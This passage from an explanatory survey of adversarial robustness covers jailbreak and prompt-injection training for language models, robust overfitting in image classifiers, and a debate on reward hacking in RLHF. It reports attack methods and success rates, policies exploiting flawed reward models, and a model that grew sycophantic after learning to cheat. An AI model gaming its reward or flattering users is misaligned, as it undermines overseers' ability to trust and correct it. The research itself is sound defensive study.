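Paulus and colleagues object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor dangerous.

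AdvGame trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker is trained to make the defender comply with harmful requests and evade harmless ones, and the defender is trained to do the reverse. For each player, a judge picks the better of two candidates instead of scoring them. The attacker is designed to ignore some of the defender's failures, so part of the gap between the attacks used in training and those met later is deliberate.

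Both players also incur a penalty for moving away from their original models. With this penalty, the defender's ideal probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the paper's setting of $\beta=0.1$, a reward lower by 1 divides the relative odds of an answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The odds never reach zero, so even the ideal defender could sometimes give an unsafe answer. The formula also doesn't depend on the attacker, whose practical role is to choose the prompts on which the defender practises.

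Paulus and colleagues tested the defenders with methods that adapt to each model. PAIR and TAP repeatedly rewrite a request in ordinary language. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text that may be unreadable. The last column shows the success of AdvGame's own attacker with ten attempts per request. Lower figures are better for the defender:

| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
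|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, but no better overall against GCG. Its Llama model also became overcautious, complying with 70% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99% for the original model.

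### Which assumptions of the bound hold for language models?

The robust loss requires a perturbation set, and neither game defines one. In both, a rewritten request counts as valid if a classifier or judge decides that it preserves the original intent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, the number of possible prompts 2,000 items long has about 10,000 digits. Training covers only those the attacker tends to write, which may be why AdvGame helps less against GCG. Paulus and colleagues aim to defend only against attacks in natural language and suggest filtering out unreadable ones separately.

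The bound also assumes that the loss is correct, but here the loss comes from a fallible judge. Reinforcement learning rewards the defender for harmful answers that the judge fails to flag, just as FGSM training rewards a network for making FGSM fail. Liu and colleagues present evidence that the judge's mistakes don't explain their gains. Self-RedTeam improved results on tests with other judges too, and training with a different classifier worked slightly better.

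The choice of judge can change the result considerably. Liu and colleagues reported that Self-RedTeam reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 39% to 22% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge to test a version of the model supplied by Self-RedTeam's developers, and found a rate of 36% both before and after Self-RedTeam training. The two evaluations may also have differed in other ways. In AdvGame, replacing the judge that compares answers with one that scores them separately raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 4.7% to 14.1%.

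The attacker is not a best response, because it makes a limited number of updates and a penalty keeps it close to its original model. AdvGame's results suggest that a better-trained attacker helps, but not always by much. When the attacker learned only the required format, not how to succeed, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on the harder disguised requests. Generating the training text with the latest models instead of running averages raised the two rates further, to 19.9% and 49.5%.

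### Testing with attackers trained afresh

One way to look for a hidden attack gap is to freeze the defended model and train a new attacker against it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) did this in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* for five models that reason at length before answering. They didn't test Self-RedTeam or AdvGame. Their defences use *consistency training*, which teaches a model to treat a prompt and an adversarially altered version of it alike. One variant trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer for both prompts. The other trains it to have matching internal activations at the few positions just before the answer begins.

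Shah and colleagues first considered prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each defended model, and these attackers succeeded almost every time against undefended models.

The new attackers reversed the ranking of the defences on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, 4.4% succeeded against the output method and 29.6% against the activation method. With newly trained attackers and a different set of tasks, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%. On Gemma-4-E4B, both defences reduced the success of fixed attacks almost to zero, but neither held up against a new attacker.

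For disguised harmful requests, the activation method kept the new attackers' success near zero on three of the five models, while the output method was much less reliable. According to Shah and colleagues, Irpan and colleagues had earlier tried both methods on models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found the output method modestly more robust.

A newly trained attacker can also be weaker than the worst case, so even the near-zero rates on those three models don't rule out a high robust loss.

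## Why can a model be robust on its training data and not on new data?

A regret bound covers only the attacks of the training run, all of which are changes to training images. Even if the training attack is perfect, the model may fail on images it has never seen. Let $\rho_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ be the average robust loss on the training examples and $\rho_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ the expected robust loss on a fresh example. Then

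$$\rho_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\rho_{\text{train}}(\theta)+\big[\rho_{\text{new}}(\theta)-\rho_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big].$$

Low regret and a good attack keep the first term small, but they don't limit the term in brackets, the *robust generalisation gap*. This gap can be very large for a network like the lookup table in Zhang and colleagues' proof.

If training never reused an image, the regret inequality would bound $\rho_{\text{new}}$ directly. The weights at the start of a round can't depend on images that training has not yet drawn, so the loss on a fresh batch is, on average, the loss on new data. The streak method of Montasser and colleagues works on new data for the same reason. But a typical run on CIFAR-10 goes through the same 50,000 images 200 times. From the second pass onwards, the network has already trained on every image in each batch, so its loss there can be far lower than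 its loss on new images.

### Sample bounds for a limited number of corruptions

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, bound the two terms separately. In their setting, an attacker can turn each input into one of at most $m$ corrupted versions, and the learner knows which. One of their examples is a manager who rounds employees' working hours up or down before a classifier decides who deserves a bonus. As in Pokutta and Xu's Theorem 4.6, the attacker is the online learner and the model player has an optimisation oracle. Training goes as follows:

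1. Give every corrupted version of every training example a weight of 1.
2. For each example separately, divide the weights by their sum to get probabilities.
3. Fit the model that makes the fewest expected errors under these probabilities.
4. Multiply the weight of every version that this model gets wrong by $1+\eta$, and return to step 2.

The output is a mixture that draws one of the $T$ fitted models at random. As with other mixtures, the attacker must choose a corruption before the model is drawn. Versions that have fooled many models gain weight, so the training of later models concentrates on them. The oracle receives the probabilities rather than a random draw, so the method avoids the flaw that Pokutta and Xu found in Ben-Tal and colleagues' algorithm.

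With $n$ training examples, the theorem guarantees that the mixture's error rate on the corrupted training set is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible after $4n\ln m/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The proof adds up errors over the examples, and averaging them instead reduces the number of rounds needed to $4\ln m/\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 2,800 rounds for 1,000 corruptions per input and still only about 3.5 million for the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation set, but no computer could store a weight for every perturbation in that set.

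For new data, Feige and colleagues assume a finite class $H$ of models. The mixture's error rates on the training set and on new inputs differ by at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^4}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

With 1,024 models, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 100,000 examples before constants. The bound doesn't depend on the number of corruptions $m$. For any fixed mixture, the worst corruption of an example gives a single error rate between 0 and 1, however many corruptions the attacker can choose from, and the average of these error rates over a random sample converges to its expected value at the usual speed. The size of the class matters because the bound has to hold for all mixtures at once. The bound doesn't depend on regret either, because it applies to every mixture regardless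 of how training found it.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, extend the result to infinite classes with a finite VC dimension $V$. The number of examples is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(mV\,\log^{3/2+\alpha}(mV)+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

for any $\alpha>0$. Halving $\epsilon$ now takes about four times as many examples instead of sixteen, but the bound grows slightly faster than in proportion to $m$. If $V=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and we ignore constants and $\alpha$, ten corruptions per input require about 100,000 examples and a thousand require about 28 million. For images the figure is astronomically large. Attias and colleagues also adapt the algorithm to problems with many classes and to regression.

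*Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. These results also show that bounds on the gap between robustness on training data and on new data must grow with the dimension of the input, unless the data have additional structure.

### A bound that follows the training run

These sample bounds do not depend on the path training took to the final model. Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, use this path to bound the robust loss of the last iterate on new data. They assume that the attack always finds the worst perturbation and that no update raises the loss on the examples just attacked. They also assume that the loss is bounded and changes by at most $C$ times the distance an input moves.

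In round $t$, the update brings the loss on the attacked training set down to $f_t(\theta_{t+1})$. The attacker then moves the images somewhere else. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the attacked training sets of rounds $t-1$ and $t$, this move raises the loss by at most $C\Delta_t$. The final training loss is therefore at most the loss reached in any given round plus $C$ times all the later moves. Averaging over the rounds counts the move into round $t$ exactly $t$ times. Adding a standard bound on the generalisation gap gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

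$$\rho_{\text{new}}(\theta_T)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}f_t(\theta_{t+1})+\frac CT\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,\Delta_t+\hat{\mathcal R}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the robust losses of the models in the class can match random signs on the training examples.

Regret bounds don't usually cover the last iterate. This one does, but only by adding the second term, which grows as the attacks drift. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacked images move by an average of only 0.001 per round, the drift term is about $5C$ after 10,000 rounds. It tends to zero only if the moves shrink faster than $1/t$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for training that keeps circling.

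A second theorem replaces the last two terms with terms that shrink with $nT$, the number of attacked examples over the whole run. The theorem can't hold if training reuses its images. Suppose the training set is a single photograph, and the network learns it within a few rounds and then stops changing. As $T$ grows, the average training loss, the drift term and all the terms in $nT$ tend to zero, although the network has learned nothing about other photographs. The theorem would need fresh images in every round.

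Shi and Liu use the drift term to explain *curriculum adversarial training*, which starts with weak attacks and gradually strengthens them. With a perturbation limit of $r_t$ in round $t$, they approximate the drift sum (without the factor $C$) as

$$J\approx r_T+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[(t+1)k_t+t\big]\,r_t,$$

leaving out a negligible term for the first round. The number $k_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the attacks change a lot from round to round. If the bracket is positive, a smaller limit lowers $J$, and if it is negative, a larger one does. Since $k_t$ tends to fall during training, they conclude that attacks should start weak and become stronger as the model settles. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a curriculum method called friendly adversarial training had a lower $J$ than standard adversarial training with both networks they tried.

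This is weak support for curricula. The bracket becomes negative only when $k_t$ is below $-t/(t+1)$, which in round 100 means that the attacks move by less than 1% of the limit. Taken literally, the formula implies that attacks should be weak for almost the whole run. A run with no attack until the last round would have a $J$ of only about $r_T$, but nobody would expect it to produce a robust network. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pang and colleagues found that methods of this kind hardly help under AutoAttack.

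### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely makes a network worse on new data, even after it has fitted every training example. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and reduced the learning rate (the step size for the weights) by a factor of ten after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error rate on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They called this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried:

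| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 levels | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet runs continued training published models, and their final error varied considerably. When the attacker was limited by straight-line distance instead, the increase on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

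A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting but not this problem. The network is still robust to PGD on those images, but not on test images. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. When the best checkpoint of each run was used, plain PGD training did about as well as TRADES, so much of the apparent progress from newer methods had come from stopping at the right time. Rice and colleagues also showed that 1,000 held-out images are enough to choose the checkpoint. On a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set.

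Other standard remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Penalising large weights left the error at 53% or more, and blanking out patches of the training images or blending pairs of them left it at about 49%. Wider networks were more robust, but they overfitted too.

### An imbalance between the two players

Wang and colleagues explain robust overfitting as a change in the balance between the network and the attacker. Before the learning rate drops, the network takes large steps and can't fit fine detail around individual images. The attacker adds non-robust features (patterns that a permitted perturbation can reverse), and the network can't memorise which ones to ignore, so accuracy under attack stays roughly level on both training and test images. After the drop, smaller steps let the network learn a more intricate boundary around each training image, and it memorises these features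 faster than the attacker can counter them.

Suppose the attacker has been adding faint dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat so that the network calls it a dog. After the drop, the network learns to call the altered photograph a cat, so it now associates some dog-like patterns with the answer "cat". Given a new photograph of a dog, an attacker can get the answer "cat" by strengthening the dog's own faint patterns, which is easier than adding patterns from another class.

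Wang and colleagues tested this account in several ways on CIFAR-10:

- **Timing.** Without a drop in the learning rate, robust overfitting didn't appear by the end of training. With a drop, it began immediately, whenever the drop came. Larger drops made it worse.
- **Memorisation.** They saved attacked training images that had fooled the network after 60 passes and tried them on the network after 150 passes or more. Without a drop, it got fewer than 25% of them right. With a drop, it got most of them right.
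- **Reversed errors.** If the network used to mistake attacked training cats for dogs, the account predicts that it will later mistake more attacked test dogs for cats. The correlation between the two rose after the drop and stayed close to zero without one.
- **Attack strength.** The overfitting was worst with a training limit of about 10 brightness levels and milder with both weaker and stronger attacks. A weak attacker adds few non-robust features to memorise, and a very strong one can keep up with the network.

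The reversed errors are the strongest evidence for this account, because a general tendency to overfit gives no obvious reason to expect them. The timing is less conclusive. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting before any drop in the learning rate, which started ten times lower than on CIFAR-10. Smoother schedules on CIFAR-10 didn't prevent it. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than a sudden change in it. This is compatible with the account, but it makes "balance" a matter of degree.

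If the network has become too strong for the attacker, training can be changed to weaken the network or strengthen the attacker. The proposed method, ReBAT, weakens the network by reducing the learning rate by a smaller factor and penalising the network for giving different predictions from a running average of its own weights. ReBAT++ also strengthens the attacker by raising the perturbation limit used in training after the learning rate drops. A limit of 12 levels improved robustness, but 16 harmed it.

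The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the smaller of two networks. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD on held-out images.

| Training method | Clean images, at the end | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 84.7% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| The same, with averaged weights | 84.9% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Distillation with averaged weights | 84.5% | 49.8% | 49.4% |
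| AWP, which favours a flat loss | 80.6% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| ReBAT | 81.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| ReBAT++ | 78.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

ReBAT removes the overfitting almost entirely, and its final network is 8.9 points more robust than the final network from standard training. Early stopping alone recovers 5.2 of those points, and early stopping with averaged weights recovers 7.6, so ReBAT itself adds a little over one point. On CIFAR-100, ReBAT ended at 27.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.8% for standard training stopped early and 19.8% for standard training run to the end.

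ReBAT also makes longer training useful again. Wang and colleagues combined it with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and extended training from 200 passes through the data to 500. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.2% to 51.3%. With averaged weights and CutMix but without ReBAT, it rose by only 0.1 points.

Distillation and AWP also prevent most of the overfitting, and neither was originally meant to balance a game, so the success of the fix is not strong evidence for the explanation. Wang and colleagues reinterpret both methods as ways of restraining the network.

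### Other explanations

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, which shares an author with the game-based account, attributes the poorer robustness on new data to the loss of useful features. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help a network tell either of them from a cat. But they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Early in training this hardly matters. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features that belong to one class, such as the shape of a car's roof. This lowers the training loss but leaves the network with fewer useful features for classifying a new image that an attacker has altered.

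The evidence comes from comparing the features the network uses for different classes under attack. In a CIFAR-10 run of 200 passes, the overlap between classes grew until pass 108, when robust test accuracy peaked, and had shrunk considerably by the end. The account also explains why distillation helps. Distillation trains the network partly on another model's probabilities, which might give a car some chance of being a truck, so the network is less likely to discard features the two classes share. With distillation, the overlap hardly changed between the best checkpoint and the last. These are correlations, however, and the shrinking overlap could be a result of memorisation rather than the cause of the lost robustness.

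*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers newer evidence for memorisation. It tracks the test images on which a network resisted attacks at its best checkpoint but not at its last. At the last checkpoint, the network still classified these images correctly without an attack, but smaller perturbations now changed its answer. It stayed robust on images whose robust features it had learned reliably. The paper concludes that the network keeps the real features and that memorised noise distorts the boundary around them. This fits the slight fall in clean error that Rice and colleagues saw. The evidence doesn't rule out the loss of shared features, because a network that has stopped using wheels to recognise cars may still recognise a car in an unperturbed image by its roof.

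A shortage of data may underlie both accounts, as the sample bounds suggest. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and no longer saw severe robust overfitting. The best checkpoint reached a robust test error of 40.2%, though the error still fluctuated widely late in training and averaged 47.1% over the last passes. Adding these images was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping.

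## Is a lack of robustness only slow learning?

If people notice every successful attack on a model and correct the model afterwards, a lack of robustness means that the model needs many corrections, which may be no worse than slow learning. Regret and mistake bounds suit this view because they limit the total loss over a run without requiring any single model to be safe.

Researchers argued about this in replies to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety. The essay's main worry is about *helper* systems, which developers use to train or check a main system. A familiar example is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as follows:

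1. A language model, called the *policy*, writes several answers to each prompt.
2. People judge which answers are better.
3. The reward model learns from these judgements to give each answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

Step 4 is in effect an attack on the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the policy can raise its score by giving more of them, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Reward models give high scores even to some gibberish, so developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model.

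Gleave rated the risk of such exploitation as high for RLHF, but low to medium for systems that imitate human demonstrations, which gain little from fooling a helper. The essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solving" it meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. According to the essay, people can reduce reward hacking by correcting the reward model while the policy trains, but the policy might find flaws faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well.

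### The argument from sample efficiency

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that RLHF with regular human feedback doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model. When the policy finds a flaw in the reward model, people see the overrated answers in the next round of feedback and mark them down. The reward model learns from these judgments, and the policy has to find another flaw. Each correction lets the policy train a little longer before its score becomes misleading.

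On this account, the reward model only has to be right, on average, about the answers that the current policy gives, not about every possible answer. Poor robustness then amounts to poor *sample efficiency*, meaning that training needs more human judgements to reach the same result. Greenblatt expected sample efficiency to keep improving, because larger models seemed to need fewer examples and companies have a commercial reason to reduce the number further. He applied the same reasoning to debate and similar schemes, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

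Gleave also pointed out that direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the policy on human judgements without a separate reward model. He doubted that this would help much. The method starts from the same objective as RLHF, so he suspected that it leaves reward hacking in place and only makes it harder to see.

### The same argument in terms of regret

In this setting the reward model is the learner and the policy is its opponent. The loss $f_t$ is the reward model's average error, measured against people's judgements, on the policy's answers in round $t$. Over a whole run, the average error equals that of the best fixed reward model in hindsight plus the regret per round. This average counts errors before people correct them, so it includes every flaw that the policy exploits. The attack gap doesn't appear, because an answer that the policy never gives does no harm. This makes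 Greenblatt's case easier than that of a deployed classifier, whose attackers may search much harder than the training attack did. The policy's penalty for moving away from the original model also helps, since it limits what the policy can do in each round.

Both sides can accept this, because it doesn't specify how large the regret is or how much work a round takes. Gleave suggested that the number of corrections needed might grow exponentially, while for a better learner it would grow linearly. Suppose people dislike any answer that has at least one of 30 quirks, and the reward model at first overrates them all. If each correction teaches the reward model to recognise one quirk wherever it appears, 30 corrections are enough. If the reward model has to learn every combination of quirks separately, the policy can force $2^{30}-1$ corrections, about a billion. Average regret tends to zero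 in both cases, but at 10,000 corrections a day the slower learner would take almost 300 years. Gleave remarked that with numbers like these, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people judge the policy's answers directly.

This way of counting also assumes that people's judgements are right. If the policy learns to fool people, low regret means only that the reward model agrees with their mistaken judgements. Greenblatt accepted that people must withstand such attempts, but regarded this as a separate problem from the reward model's robustness.

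### What the two sides conceded

Gleave first responded that explicit adversarial training, with practical amounts of computation, had made models more robust but still very vulnerable. He saw no reason why the implicit adversarial training in RLHF should do better. He later mostly agreed with Greenblatt that, for ordinary RLHF with repeated human feedback, poor robustness is equivalent to poor sample efficiency. He wrote that, at worst, the process would never converge and the policy would move from one exploit to the next, much like the cycles in simpler games, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He expected the process to work in practice with enough human data and some tuning.

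Greenblatt agreed that there are good reasons to improve robustness outside this setting. For instance, a reward model that never gave a decent score to a very bad answer could screen a deployed model's outputs when a single error might be catastrophic.

They still disagreed about the size of the regret term. Greenblatt took RLHF's commercial popularity as a sign that its need for data was manageable. Gleave thought this evidence came mainly from tasks where RLHF works, often because the original model already knows how to do the task. Teaching a model to do something better than any human might take far more training steps, and people could not supply judgements fast enough. Developers would then rely on the reward model for longer between corrections, which would give the policy more time to exploit it.

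Gleave also disagreed about debate and similar schemes, which developers use when answers are too complex for people to judge unaided. He objected that people then can't supply the corrections the argument depends on. In terms of regret, nobody observes the loss $f_t$, so the learner has nothing to update on. He suggested that the helper might learn to answer "I don't know" to suspicious inputs, and the oversight scheme could then work on those cases. He thought this would still be hard, though perhaps easier than full robustness.

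Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether an exploit does lasting damage. Gleave worried that if training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might teach the policy to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. Greenblatt expected the effects to be mostly harmless. Regret can't be used to settle this, because it counts the reward model's errors, not their effect on the policy. Gleave suggested returning the policy to its last checkpoint after each correction and retraining it with the improved reward model. This would need more human data, and the extra amount would measure how much the lack of robustness matters. Gleave later said that lasting damage was not central to his view.

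### Go programs after nine rounds of correction

Go is a favourable test for correction because the rules decide who won. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but researchers had already trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. People can learn to avoid this *cyclic attack* from a short explanation.

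In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), including Gleave, tried to correct the weakness with nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the defender trained until its results stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker again to beat the improved defender. They also tested official versions of KataGo, whose developer had been adding cyclic positions to its training since December 2022.

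The table shows how these defenders did against attackers trained to beat them. Search is the number of positions the defender examines before each move, and more search makes the defender stronger. The compute column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Search | Attacker | Compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before correction | 4,096 | Original cyclic attacker | 10% | 97% |
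| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New attacker, not cyclic | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Last attacker of the series | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | New cyclic attacker | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | The same new attacker | 5% | 4% |

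The defender learned from each round. With at least 16 positions of search, it usually beat the attacker it had just trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones, so it wasn't forgetting. But it didn't generalise. All the attackers in the series used versions of the cyclic attack that look much the same to a human, yet each new version worked until the defender had trained on it.

This supports Gleave's view of the regret term, since the program didn't learn in nine rounds what a beginner learns from one explanation. The new attacker in the last two rows also took only about 1,400 days of computation on a single graphics processor, while the nine rounds had added about 6,600 days to the defender's training.

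However, the defence did make new attacks harder to train than attacks on an undefended KataGo, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's own summary of the work. This is clearly true when the defender searches a lot, as the 4% in the table shows, but doubtful when it searches little. Against a defender that examined 256 positions per move, the new attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 days of computation, less than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the original KataGo.

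The experiment is also harsher than the case Greenblatt had in mind. It stops correcting the defender and then lets an attacker train against it for as long as necessary, whereas in RLHF the policy gets only a limited amount of training between corrections. Tseng and colleagues themselves suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, which would fit the idea of slow learning. In their procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. In RLHF, finding the flaws takes almost no extra computation because the policy does it during its ordinary training, and the main resource needed is human judgement.

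### Do larger models need fewer corrections?

Greenblatt's forecast depends on larger models learning more from each correction. The essay had called for measurements of how robustness changes with scale, and Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, again including Gleave, provided some in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, for instance as spam or not spam. The main attack was GCG, which here added ten word fragments to the end of each text. In each round of adversarial training, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and from clean data.

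Adversarial training worked quickly. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% after five rounds, or about 1,000 attacked texts, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, as Greenblatt expected. This may be partly because they were often more robust before adversarial training. They kept that lead during training but didn't extend it.

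Larger models needed more total computation because each round used more. In RLHF, however, human judgements are usually the bottleneck, so the number of examples is a more relevant measure than computation. These experiments had no such bottleneck. Adding a few word fragments to a spam message leaves it spam, so the correct label was already known.

The results on computation were less favourable to defenders. Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, given how much the defender has used on adversarial training. If the defender uses $D$, the amount the attacker needs grows roughly like $D^s$, and $s$ was below 1 for every model size. With $s=0.5$, for example, doubling the defender's computation would increase the attacker's by a factor of only about 1.4. But for the same amount of computation used on defence, larger models took more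 computation to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more computation than defending it.

Their tests with unfamiliar attacks produced evidence for both sides. Models trained against GCG also resisted a weaker attack that works differently. When GCG inserted its text 90% of the way through the message instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it put the text at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Larger models therefore seem to generalise further from each correction, but even they needed separate training for what a person would consider the same trick.

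### Correcting reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested correction on the kind of model in dispute. Their attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. It exposed flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they examined.

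Bukharin and colleagues corrected a reward model by pairing each bad answer with an ordinary one, labelling the ordinary one as better, and training a new reward model on the enlarged data. They then trained a new attacker against the new model. About 1,000 such pairs worked best, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the corrected reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model.

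This is close to what Greenblatt described, since a modest number of corrections let the policy train longer before it went wrong. The corrections didn't require human judgements, because the second reward model identified the bad answers. But the two rounds tripled the computation RLHF needed, and in a test with simulated preferences the best policy was only slightly better than without them.

The result is less reassuring about other kinds of flaws. The attack can't find a bad answer that both reward models overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues measured robustness with the same type of attacker they had used in training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. So the small number of rounds may mean that the reward model had few flaws left, or that this attacker couldn't find the remaining ones.

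*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models are harder to exploit. Policies trained with them drifted less from the original model, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. Increasing the strength of adversarial training from medium to high made no statistically significant difference to the judge's preferences. As with the limit of two rounds, this could mean that a little correction is enough or that more of the same correction stops helping.

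Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, studied whether exploits and corrections carry over between tasks. They trained a "hacker" to exploit a reward model and an "auditor" to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. This favours Greenblatt's view, because developers then don't have to correct every flaw separately. But a hacker that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear), although nothing had rewarded it for that. This somewhat supports Gleave's earlier worry about lasting damage, since correcting the cheating might leave the sycophancy in place.

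## What do such bounds offer when one failure is too many?

Correcting a model after each failure is acceptable only if people can tolerate the failures. Regret and mistake bounds limit a total or an average, so they can hold even when a run includes a disaster. A failure rate of one in a million means about a thousand failures over a billion uses. A 99% chance of no failure over those billion uses requires a rate of about one in a hundred billion.

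Tests can hardly confirm a rate that low. In the earlier example, the streak method needed 540 new examples in a row to confirm a robust loss below 1%. To confirm a loss below one in a hundred billion, it would need about 540 billion examples.

The bounds also don't account for how bad each error is. Freund and Schapire's bound allows about 118 extra errors over 10,000 rounds when each error has a loss of at most 1. If the maximum loss is a million instead, the bound becomes an extra loss of about 118 million, because the proof first rescales all losses to lie between 0 and 1. That still allows about 118 extra errors of the worst kind. Over a longer run, the bound on the average number of extra errors per round falls, but the bound on the total rises, reaching about 1,180 after a million rounds.

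### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

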